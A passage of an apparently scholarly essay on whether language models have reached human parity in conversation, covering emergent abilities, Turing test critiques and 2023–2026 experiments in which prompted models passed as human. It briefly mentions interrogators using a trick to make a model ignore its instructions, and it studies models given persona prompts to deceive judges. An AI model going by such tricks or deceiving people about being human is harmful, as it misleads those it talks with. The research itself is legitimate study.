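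The most useful experiments since then have repeated the same training run many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers of various sizes and tested them on sums longer than those in the training data. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting conditions, yet at many sizes they fell into two groups, one that had learned to add long numbers and one that had not. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Developers normally train only one model of each size, so they see a jump at whichever size first succeeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of marking answers right or wrong, so the scoring method can't explain them.

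Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and checked when each model learned to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the small models never did, but all the models with 160 million parameters or more succeeded, and larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next, when the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied that pattern of attention into the version saved just before the rise, that version gained most of the ability too.

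Sudden jumps in single abilities are real in these experiments, although the models are tiny by present standards. Many such jumps can add up to the smooth loss curves of the scaling laws. If a model learns thousands of small abilities at different moments, it improves in thousands of small steps, which look like a smooth curve when averaged together.

Results across large numbers of tests and models are mixed. Berti and colleagues describe Sun and Wang's analysis of 12 tests and several thousand models, which found many irregular curves but no sharp transitions. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On some of the others, performance got worse as models got larger or showed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that carefully chosen measures reduce this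 irregularity but cannot remove it.

Researchers have begun to predict jumps in ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that in controlled settings, an early sign inside the model shows when it will acquire an ability in a particular training run. The paper could not confirm this for individual runs of publicly available models, because the ability appeared at the same point in every run of one family. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that experts still disagree about how predictable these jumps are.

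Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right about many of the original examples, but wrong to suggest that nearly all of them would disappear with better measurement. Their explanation fits the Turing test particularly well, because a machine gets no credit for losing narrowly or for good replies in a conversation it fails. Its score could rise suddenly even if nothing inside the machine changed suddenly.

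### The weakest ability

Conversation can turn to anything a person knows, so a machine may improve at almost everything and still fail to seem human because of what it does worst. Its average performance is therefore a poor guide to whether it will pass. Suppose a machine handles 95 subjects out of 100 as a person would, and an interrogator tries ten at random. Its probability of passing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and further improvement on the 95 subjects doesn't change that figure. An interrogator who knows one of the five weak subjects can expose the machine with a single question.

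French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, took this argument much further. He accepted that a machine which passed the test would be intelligent, but thought that only something that had lived a human life could pass. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Its philosophers decide that a thing certainly flies if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test. In French's view, the Turing test likewise detects only human intelligence. It also cannot measure degrees of intelligence, although a dog is plainly more intelligent than a spider.

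French supported this with questions whose answers depend on unconscious associations. The interrogator first asks a sample of people to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or dry leaves as a hiding place. She then asks the two partners the same questions and identifies the human as the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's average. No dictionary includes the fact that children hide in piles of leaves, so French thought the interrogator would always be able to identify the computer. He also argued that nobody could ban such questions, because ordinary questions about jokes, poems or advertising slogans depend on the same associations.

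In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a program without a body could find these associations in the statistics of written text. Turney's method was crude, but language models learn from far more text. Under French's scoring rule, a program that had learned the average ratings exactly would beat every real person, since each person's ratings differ somewhat from the average.

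Interrogators now pick some machines over real people as the human, so French was wrong to say that only a being with human experience could pass the test as people usually run it. Few interrogators look for the machine's weakest ability. In the 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Those who said something strange, or tried a known trick for making a language model ignore its instructions, were most often right about which participant was human.

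French's point about what the test detects has held up better. Interrogators explained their choices mainly by writing style and conversational flow, and seldom by knowledge or reasoning. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judging a partner human because they did not know something that any AI should know. A machine can therefore fail by being too capable, and its makers would have to hide some of its knowledge to make it seem more human.

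### Springs on the shoes

Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, explained why a contest can show no progress while the science behind it advances. Shieber had been a referee at the first Loebner Prize contest, and compared it with a prize for human-powered flight. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 to the first team to fly a half-mile figure of eight by muscle power, and a team won it in 1977. Shieber thought the prize worked because the task was just beyond the technology of the day.

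Then he imagined a similar prize in 1492, with a contest every year for the highest flight. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first one. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs for the next contest. After 25 years, the head of the prize committee announces little progress in human flight. The organiser of the real contest had said nearly the same of conversation programs in 1991, 25 years after ELIZA. The winner of that contest won again the following year with the same strategy.

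The story gives a good reason to ignore a contest whose goal is far away. Studying anatomy or the flight of birds would not have won anyone the 1492 prize, even if it was the right thing to do. Text prediction turned out to be to machine conversation what the wing was to flight, and in its early years it would not have helped a contestant either.

But the story would have protected AI research from criticism whether or not the research was making progress. In 1994 Shieber could point to progress on restricted tasks, and he expected that some of the many small results might lead to a dramatic demonstration at "an unpredictable time in the future". Researchers in a field that was making no real progress could have said the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measure of progress other than the contest, and prediction error was not a convincing one until about 2020.

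### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky and Bostrom have suggested that people also misjudge the scale of intelligence. We spend our lives comparing people with one another, so the distance from a slow learner to a genius seems enormous. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, it may be quite short, since all people have very similar brains. A machine that improves steadily would then spend a long time below the human range, cross it quickly, and seem to leap from stupidity to brilliance.

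Chess is evidence against this. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from MIT, won a tournament game against an amateur. Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years later. If computing power doubled every two years over that period, it grew about 30,000-fold while machines crossed the range from amateur to champion. Yudkowsky and Bostrom could answer that chess is a narrow skill in which people differ far more than they do in general intelligence. That may be true, but then we can't use their argument to predict much about any particular ability until someone has measured how much people differ in it.

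Conversation seems to have progressed faster than chess. GPT-3 was awkward to talk to in 2020, and by 2025 interrogators judged one of its successors to be human more often than they did real people. But training compute was also growing much faster than chess hardware had. It rose about 3,000-fold in those five years, assuming the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports. That is about 3.5 orders of magnitude, not much less than the 4.5 for chess. The comparison is rough, because one figure is for training and the other is for the speed of a running machine, and nobody has established that GPT-3 conversed as well as the least fluent people.

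Chess progress was also easier to see because chess has a rating scale. The physicist Arpad Elo's system originally used the formula for the choice between two partners, with 200 rating points as one unit. A player 200 points below an opponent scores about 24%, and one 1,400 points below the world champion has practically no chance. Chess programs could play weaker people, and their ratings climbed in public year after year. If they had been tested only against the champion, they would have scored nothing for decades and then risen suddenly. The Turing test has no weaker opponents. Presenting Goostman as a young boy was something like providing one, but it made the test less informative.

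### Seeming human, being useful and being able

One objection is that people have treated simple programs as minds since 1966, when machines were nowhere near parity. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy to talk to ELIZA. According to Shieber, Weizenbaum was disturbed at the 1991 contest by how easily the programs fooled people. In the 1970s, psychiatrists read typed interviews with paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that imitated such patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart.

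Shieber's explanation is that people are so good at finding patterns that they find them where there are none, as in clouds and horoscopes. PARRY's role also excused its poor replies, as Goostman's later did, because psychiatrists expect a paranoid patient to ignore questions or change the subject. In the detection model, the role reduced d without making the program more capable.

The objection is right to a point, and the claim that a machine seems human only near parity should be limited to cases where the interrogator is trying to identify the machine, can ask about anything, and has a real person for comparison. The secretary already knew that ELIZA was a program. She responded to it as if it understood her, but she didn't mistake it for a person. Even under these conditions, interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment judged ELIZA to be the human 23% of the time, so a moderate pass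 rate can't by itself show that a machine is close to parity.

Usefulness is another matter again, because a user can throw away a bad answer. Suppose that half of a program's answers are good and the user can recognise the bad ones at a glance. Getting 20 good answers takes about 40 attempts, which may well be worth it. Under the strict rule, the same program would pass as human in one 20-reply conversation in a million. With nine good answers in ten, the user needs about 22 attempts, while the program still fails 88% of its Turing tests. (If bad answers are hard to recognise, much of this advantage disappears.)

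GPT-4o shows that a machine can be useful without seeming human. OpenAI released it in 2024, and it was soon answering questions and writing programs for millions of ChatGPT users. In the 2025 experiment, with only brief instructions to pass as human, it won 21% of its games, about the same as ELIZA, although it was clearly more useful and more capable. People who waited for a machine to seem human before taking the technology seriously would have missed years of useful work.

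A machine's ability is different from both its closeness to parity and how human it seems. French's helicopter flies better than a seagull in many respects but would fail the seagull test every time. A machine can also come to seem more human without becoming more capable. GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, won 36% of its games with the brief instructions and 73% when Jones and Bergen told it to act as an introverted young person who uses slang.

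## What Turing tests from 2023 to 2026 found

The first mass Turing test of language models was an online game called Human or Not. In 2023, its players chatted for two minutes with either another player or a language model, then guessed which it was. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month. Players guessed right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a machine. The designers had given the machines life stories, slang and deliberate mistakes, and had some of them leave mid-chat.

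Jones and Bergen tested far fewer people under better controls. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in the 2023 experiment, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and judged real people to be human in 66%. In the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen found rates of 54% for GPT-4, 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA. GPT-4's rate in 2024 was therefore about 70% of the way from ELIZA's to that of real people.

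The three-party test gives a very different picture of the same kind of model.

### The three-party test

When earlier teams ran the three-party test with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) tested newer models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants played 1,023 games of up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages.

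All the language models got brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 also got the persona prompt described earlier, of an introverted young person who uses slang. The last column of the table converts the overall pass rate into the detection model's distance d. A negative d means the machine seemed more human than the person.

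| Machine | Pass rate, all games | Students | Online workers | Distance d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 69% | 76% | −0.9 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 56% | 45% | 65% | −0.2 |
| LLaMa-3.1, brief instructions | 38% | 26% | 47% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5, brief instructions | 36% | 28% | 42% | 0.5 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, brief instructions | 21% | 17% | 25% | 1.1 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real people in both groups by a statistically significant margin. LLaMa-3.1 did so only among the online workers and was about level with the students.

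The bottom half of the table matters more for the old argument about computing power, because GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, and GPT-4.5 with brief instructions was not reliably better than ELIZA in either group. ELIZA needed no training, while even GPT-3, which is four years older than GPT-4o, took a vast amount of compute to train. Someone who ran this test with brief instructions only and used the pass rate to measure progress could have concluded that conversation programs had hardly improved since 1966.

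The persona prompt shifted GPT-4.5's d by about 1.4 units, though the model itself was unchanged. That is about two and a half times the difference in d between ELIZA and GPT-4.5 with brief instructions. So d measures how human a machine appears in this game, but is a very poor measure of what the machine can do.

Computing power was still relevant. ELIZA could not have followed a persona prompt, and Jones and Bergen chose GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 after trying seven models with five prompts. Training gave these two models the ability to play a part, but this hardly affected their scores until a prompt gave them a persona.

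ELIZA's score depends partly on what people now expect from AI. Several interrogators judged it human because it seemed sarcastic or uncooperative, and one explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". In 1966 nobody had a polite, talkative chatbot to compare it with, so the success of language models such as ChatGPT may have made ELIZA seem more human.

### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators most often made small talk. In half of the games, they also asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19%, they asked outright whether the partner was human, and in 13% they checked whether the partner knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the screen.

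Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate experiences such as being in love or feeling wind on the face because they have read so much about them. Kapor had expected questions about such experiences to expose the machine, but in a five-minute chat, at least, models seem able to answer them convincingly from written descriptions alone.

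Interrogators gave the partner's language as a reason for their verdict in 27% of cases, and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Many cited only a feeling. The students identified the person more often than the online workers did. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they also did better with nearly every other kind of question. Sharing a campus with the real person may have helped, since they could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, they mistook GPT-4.5 with the persona for their fellow student more than two times in three.

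### What the persona prompt hides

In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) quotes Bergen as saying that the models can appear human but are less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". On this view, the experimenters supplied part of the skill by writing the persona.

A Finnish experiment from the same year suggests that a newer model can write its own persona prompt when asked. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their planned Turing test to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt. The prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone. It specified short replies with small hesitations and unfinished sentences, and ruled out lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. Its stated aim was to be credible as an ordinary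 person rather than to seem clever or helpful. Segersven and Henttonen added only an instruction to match the length of the real person's answer, and the model passed.

Most of these instructions are about style, which small models can also learn. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, used the transcripts of the three-party games to build a score, based on sixteen traits, for how human a conversation seems. Short, casual replies raised the score most, and small typing mistakes also raised it, while natural, idiomatic phrasing lowered it. The researchers then trained seven models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, to score higher. The gains had no clear relationship to model size. This suggests that a gain in apparent humanness may not be a sign of more computing power, although GPT-5 did the scoring in this comparison, and no interrogator was trying to identify the machine.

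The persona also fools machine judges. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave various programs 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party games and asked which conversation in each pair was between two people. The table compares two language models with the original interrogators.

| Judge | Correct, machine without a persona | Correct, machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|
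| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| The human interrogators | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine text, was right 89% of the time overall, more often than either language model, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. It relies on the statistics of word choice, which evidently still reveal a machine when it writes in lower case and uses slang. However, GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA's stock phrases do not have the statistics of a language model's text. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

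The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. The interrogators had to think of questions while they chatted, whereas the programs read finished transcripts. The best programs are also newer than the models they were judging, so they may have been trained on similar text. But the transcripts clearly contained evidence that the interrogators had missed. GPT-4.5 with its persona had therefore reached parity with people when human interrogators were judging, but other methods could still easily tell it from a person.

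### Whether longer conversations expose the machine

Under the accumulation rule, any real difference should be easier to detect in a conversation longer than five minutes. Jones and Bergen tested this in a third experiment with fifteen-minute games, in which 205 new online workers played 396 games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Interrogators still could not reliably tell the two language models from real people. GPT-5's lead over the real people was barely statistically significant.

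For two of the machines, we can compare these results with those from the five-minute games among online workers. Three times as much independent evidence should multiply d by about 1.7. ELIZA's pass rate should then have fallen from 27% to about 15%, close to its actual rate of 17%. LLaMa-3.1 was already ahead of people in the short games, winning 65% of them, so its win rate should have risen to about 74%, but it fell to 56%. That fall could be chance, but 56% is well below the prediction.

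So the rule works for ELIZA but not for LLaMa-3.1. One possible explanation is that interrogators judge a language model mostly by its style, which they can do from the first few messages, so twenty more in the same style tell them little. A longer conversation could also lower the pass rate if interrogators find that someone who seemed convincingly casual at first has little of substance to say. ELIZA differs because it ignores what people say, so each reply gives interrogators more evidence that it is a program.

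Other experiments have also found that length matters less than expected. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 participants pairs of group discussions under the same Reddit post, one written by real users and the other by a language model in the voices of several users. Participants gave 1,205 verdicts and were right in 61% of them. They were right less often when the model was Meta's Llama 3 (56%) than when it was GPT-4o (66%).

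Bouleimen and colleagues had expected longer discussions to be easier to judge, but length had no significant effect overall. Participants did better with eight comments than with one. With sixteen they were close to guessing, perhaps because they got tired or stopped reading carefully. (Bouleimen and colleagues point out that the machine discussions fooled people more often than the 30% in Turing's forecast, but that is still short of parity.)

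Hager and colleagues found no simple effect of conversation length on the programs' accuracy either, even though programs don't get tired. GPTZero did about equally well at most lengths, while the language models' accuracy went up and down. Few of the transcripts were very long, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Despite these results, judges might be able to identify the machines in a much longer interview. Each interview in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet lasts two hours, and the judges would presumably plan their questions. Jones and Bergen propose tests of an hour or more, judges with expert knowledge, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback.

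### The test in Finnish

Before their experiment, Segersven and Henttonen registered a prediction that judges would identify GPT-5.2 as the machine more often than chance, for three reasons. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language, and in earlier experiments of this kind even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had found it hard to pass as members of the majority.

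In May 2026, 36 judges completed a game with no time limit. They wrote questions, received one answer to each from a person and one from the model, and gave a verdict after each pair. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 (47%) were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 were so uncertain that Segersven and Henttonen counted them as undecided.

With only 33 decided verdicts, judges who could pick out the person 60% of the time would still get 17 or fewer right about one time in five. The experiment therefore shows that the judges weren't good at the task, but it doesn't establish exact parity. Although the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, the typical judge asked only five questions, and judges also had to answer another player's questions on the same screen. The model also had access to the length of the real person's answer, which removed a clue that judges might otherwise have used.

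In 23 cases a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Only 2 of those verdicts were right, while 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. When two replies gave advice for one's ten-year-old self, one judge picked the model's, which had a missing comma and a slangy verb, as the human reply over one that recommended buying Bitcoin at eighteen. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier research, where people imitated members of other groups, but these judges would have done better to ignore it.

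Judges did a little better than chance when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings, or tested for known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the outcome depends as much on what judges believe about AI as on the model. They also mention a 2025 test among rock climbers, in which a language model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Kapor predicted this sort of gap, and finding it took judges who knew climbing from experience.

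### Speech

Machines did much worse when people could hear them. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They recorded 20- to 60-second conversations in English or Chinese between these systems and 28 volunteers. Then 397 people listened to recordings and decided whether the second speaker was human.

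Listeners judged the systems to be human in 7% to 31% of cases. They judged real people to be human in 87% of cases in English and 70% in Chinese. Across 2,968 judgements, they were right about 73% of the time, and 84% of the time when the recording was of a machine.

The procedure gave the machines several advantages. Li and colleagues removed conversations in which the system admitted to being a machine, and they evened out the pauses. Many of the systems could not handle interruptions, and most of the human conversations chosen had none. Listeners could not ask questions. So these systems were a long way from parity, although all nine date from 2025 or earlier and the result may not hold for newer ones.

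When people rated the recordings on eighteen traits, the machines came close to human speakers on logical coherence and on remembering what had been said. They fell furthest behind on rhythm and stress, emotion, and manner, which was too formal and too agreeable. For instance, when a user mentioned a five-day trip to Korea, a typical system might reply that this was absolutely amazing. The machines also seldom hesitated or breathed audibly.

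Li and colleagues also used speech synthesis programs to read out whole conversations, some of which were lightly edited transcripts of real people talking. These recordings passed as human more often than most of the nine systems did, although the voices had similar flaws. The systems' trouble therefore lay in how they took part in a conversation as well as in how they sounded.

These results fit the argument about the weakest ability. A language model can match people in typed conversation because typing hides most of what it does badly. Turing chose typed messages so that a machine would not lose because of its voice. The speech results therefore do not undermine a pass in the form he described, though they are evidence against taking such a pass to mean that machines now converse like people in general.

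### Groups and people one knows

People in the Reddit study only read the discussions, whereas Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 programs into live three-minute group chats of four, then asked everyone which of the others were human. The people were accurate 72% of the time, but half of the participants they called human were machines.

The programs ran on small open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, well below the leading models of the time, and they made simple mistakes. People wrote about five words per message, while the machines wrote more than three times as many. The machines also sent most of the messages and made half as many spelling errors. A prompt that enforced short messages might have improved their chances, so the experiment shows how small models perform with less careful instructions, not how well machines can ever do in groups.

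Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a machine could pass as one particular man. His friends and colleagues chose him over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. When the machine competed against his friends, who were also imitating him, interrogators took the machine for him in 7 of 10 rounds. In 30 separate rounds with only human players, all of whom knew one another, interrogators identified the right person 17 times.

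None of these three results differs reliably from chance. They suggest that ten minutes of chat on a set topic is a weak test of identity even for friends. The rules barred personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what someone had given a friend for a birthday, and those are the questions a suspicious friend would ask first. The machine also had a lot of help, because it ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and could search 434,085 messages from about ten years of the man's archive, along with his account of his life and his personality test results.

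Wellyanto and colleagues cite another experiment with a ten-year message archive, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the person being imitated was to have written them. Machine replies failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers, so matching human replies for one kind of judge does not guarantee matching them for another.

### How much depends on the judge

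The evidence is mixed on whether experience with AI helps judges. In the three-party games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who would identify the person. In speech tests, Li and colleagues found that the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. Text and speech may differ because regular users learn to recognise a chatbot's default manner. A persona prompt removes that manner from typed text, but the speech systems of 2025 mostly kept it despite instructions to be more human.

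*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, October 2026), a study with 3,824 participants, measured how much evidence judges leave unused. People and models answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. Judges saw one answer from a person and one from a model, and had to pick either the human one or the machine one. Zhao and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a simple statistical program that used only features such as length, punctuation and typing errors.

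They measured the interrogators' performance with d′, which comes from the same theory as d. The value of d′ is zero for an interrogator who is guessing and higher for one who can tell the two sources apart.

| | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| People picking the human answer (d′) | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| People picking the machine answer (d′) | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Statistical program, accuracy | 98% | 93% |

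In the task closest to a Turing test, people's ability to tell the model's answers from human ones fell by three-quarters between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The answers had become more alike, but the program could still tell them apart more than nine times out of ten. People had relied mainly on length to identify GPT-4, whose answers were too long. GPT-5's answers were much closer to human length, and most people did not make full use of the remaining clues, such as denser punctuation and a lack of typing errors.

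When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the interrogator, it did much better than people, with a d′ of about 2 in both tasks. GPT-4 had done worse than chance at picking the human answer, with a d′ of −1.11, because it judged the longer answers to be human.

These were single written answers, and the judges could not ask follow-up questions. But the study separates two causes of parity that a pass rate combines: the machine's text has become the same as human text, or the judges miss the differences. These results and those of Hager and colleagues suggest that the second cause accounts for much of the success so far. A rapid rise in the pass rate therefore need not reflect an equally rapid change in the machine, because a modest improvement may be enough if it removes the one clue judges were using.

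### Imitation and intelligence

Rapaport distinguishes people who see signs of thinking in the models that passed, people who accept that the models passed but deny that this shows intelligence, and people who do not accept that the models passed.

The last group can point out that without the persona prompt, the models failed among the students. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions from someone, including ELIZA, and that a model with no prompt would lose by saying it is an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way without the prompt. This is a good answer, and the Finnish experiment strengthens it because its model wrote the persona.

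A pass rate of 73% raises a different problem, because a machine indistinguishable from a person would win only about half the time. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so if two people competed for the interrogator's vote, one might well win most of the time. They add that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act as an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang. Testing this would be easy and would show how much of GPT-4.5's lead came from the role.

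The more important criticism is that the models imitate the surface of conversation and that people are easily fooled. Jones and Bergen accept part of this, because ELIZA's 23% suggests that some interrogators were gullible or not paying attention, and interrogators' reasons were mostly about style. But in the three-party test, a machine has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to seem human. Jones and Bergen conclude that a model cannot pass through tricks alone, although it may fail for superficial reasons.

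A program that ignored what people said to it would lose most of its games, as ELIZA did, however good its slang was. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that GPT-4.5 is just a better ELIZA. But it doesn't show that the winning margin came from intelligence, because the two versions of GPT-4.5 were equally intelligent and one won twice as many games as the other. Understanding the conversation seems necessary for passing, but once a program can do that, its style has a large effect on how often it wins.

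Segersven and Henttonen make a stronger claim for the test, arguing that the critics underestimate how much a speaker has to know to talk as a member of a community, since people normally acquire that knowledge by living in the community for years. Their evidence supports this for everyday Finnish, but the climbers' test shows that a machine may have a community's vocabulary without being able to give a convincing account of its members' experiences.

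Jones and Bergen describe the test as one of humanlikeness, and only indirectly of intelligence. In 1950 a lack of intelligence was the obvious thing that would give a machine away, so humanlikeness and intelligence could be treated as the same thing. They no longer can be when interrogators take a gap in knowledge as evidence that they are talking to a person. The result also depends on people's changing expectations of machines. Li and colleagues think that passing may become harder as the public gets used to AI, in which case a model that has reached parity could lose it without changing.

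## Why the remaining distance has no agreed measure

People who ask how close machines are to human conversation usually want a fraction, such as a third or nine-tenths of the way. The pass rate in the three-party Turing test has a clear end point, 50%, but it doesn't give that fraction because it hardly moves while a machine is far from parity and then climbs steeply. The distance d in the detection model corrects for this, but a new prompt changed GPT-4.5's d by 1.4 units with no change to the model. Compute doesn't give a fraction either, because engineers can count operations exactly but nobody knows how many correspond to parity.

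### What a fraction of the distance requires

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps. Warming a room from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change as warming it from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero.

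Most AI tests do little more than rank models. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly is better at them than one that answers 60%, but the next 10 points may be far harder or far easier to gain than the last 10.

To work out what fraction F of a distance a machine has covered, one needs its starting point s, its present position x and the end point e:

$$F = \frac{x - s}{e - s}.$$

Calculating F, the fraction of the distance covered, requires equal steps and a known end point, but not a true zero. A room that has warmed from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius on its way to 30 has covered half the distance. The fraction is the same in Fahrenheit, where the room has gone from 50 to 68 on its way to 86. F changes if someone stretches one part of the scale more than another, for example by taking logarithms. An ordinal scale gives only the order of its values, so any such stretching is equally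 valid and F could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

Suppose a conversation program used to make a bad mistake in 40% of its replies and now makes one in 10% of them, while people make one in 5% of theirs. Suppose also that each halving of the error rate takes ten times as much compute.

| Unit | Start | Now | Parity | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 replies | 40 | 10 | 5 | 86% |
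| Halvings of the error rate | 0 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Compute (start = 1) | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

All three percentages are correct. Someone who reads the replies will notice the drop in errors and think the program is close to human level, while the person who pays for the computers will see that nine-tenths of the bill is still to come. The 10% figure doesn't imply a long wait, because if compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds for leading language models, the last factor of ten takes about 17 months.

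The end point matters as much as the unit. If people really make a bad mistake in only 2.5% of replies, the program has covered 80% of the distance measured in errors, 50% measured in halvings of the error rate, and 1% measured in compute. A small mistake in estimating people's error rate barely changes the first figure but cuts the last to a tenth of its value.

### Asking experts for the fraction

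One way to avoid choosing a unit is to ask experts directly what fraction of the distance their field has covered. The economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, did this informally from 2012 to 2017 in *AI Progress Estimate*. He asked people with twenty years in a field how far it had come towards human-level ability in that time. His own guess for research on probability was 5 to 10%, and colleagues at a conference roughly agreed.

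Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise an expert could look back, define the field by the parts that had gone well, and report splendid progress. These are some of the answers:

| Expert | Field | Distance covered in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | analogical reasoning | 5% |
| Murray Shanahan | knowledge representation | 10% |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | natural language processing | 20% |
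| Henry Kautz, 2016 | language | 10% |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | robotic grasping | less than 1% |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | constraint satisfaction | already past human level |

Hanson concluded from the typical answer that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) turns such answers into dates. It divides the years elapsed by the fraction of progress made in them to get the total time, then subtracts the years elapsed. An answer of 5% in twenty years implies 400 years in total, with 380 still to go. If the answer dates from 2012, that leaves 372 years from 2020, which is also the median AI Impacts got from Hanson's fifteen or so experts.

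In 2016 AI Impacts asked a larger group of machine learning researchers a similar question. It asked how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the way to human-level ability the area had come since they started. The same arithmetic, applied to 107 answers, gave a median of 36 years from 2020. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten, even though they came from the same method.

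Much of the difference seems to come from experience, since Hanson had asked only veterans.

| Time in the field (2016 survey) | Respondents | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| at least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Eight people is very few, but the pattern is clear enough. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so newcomers had seen mainly the good years, or that newcomers overestimate the significance of recent progress. In the same survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating, which fits the first explanation.

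Acceleration alone can produce a gap of this kind between people who agree on every fact. Suppose a field's level doubles every five years, from 1 in 1996 to 8 in 2011 and 16 in 2016, and human level is 100. Someone who joined in 1996 has seen the field cover 15 of the 99 points to human level in twenty years, and a straight-line projection puts the rest 112 years away. Someone who joined in 2011 has seen it cover 8 of the remaining 92 points in five years, and the same method gives about 53 years. If the doubling continues, the field will reach human level in about 13 years.

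Critics of the method also argue that the steady progress of the past twenty years came with enormous growth in computing power, so extending that rate of progress for 372 years assumes that the growth continues too. At Grace's figure of a tenfold fall in price every four years, that growth would amount to 93 orders of magnitude, which no physical computer could deliver. Either progress would have stopped long before then, or the veterans' percentages would have had to rise much faster than a straight line.

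In the 2016 answers, people who described progress in machine learning as a whole implied that human level was 32 years away, while those who described a narrow subfield implied 44 years. AI Impacts notes that one would expect the reverse if the whole field reaches human level only when each part does. The respondents were probably not all using the same scale.

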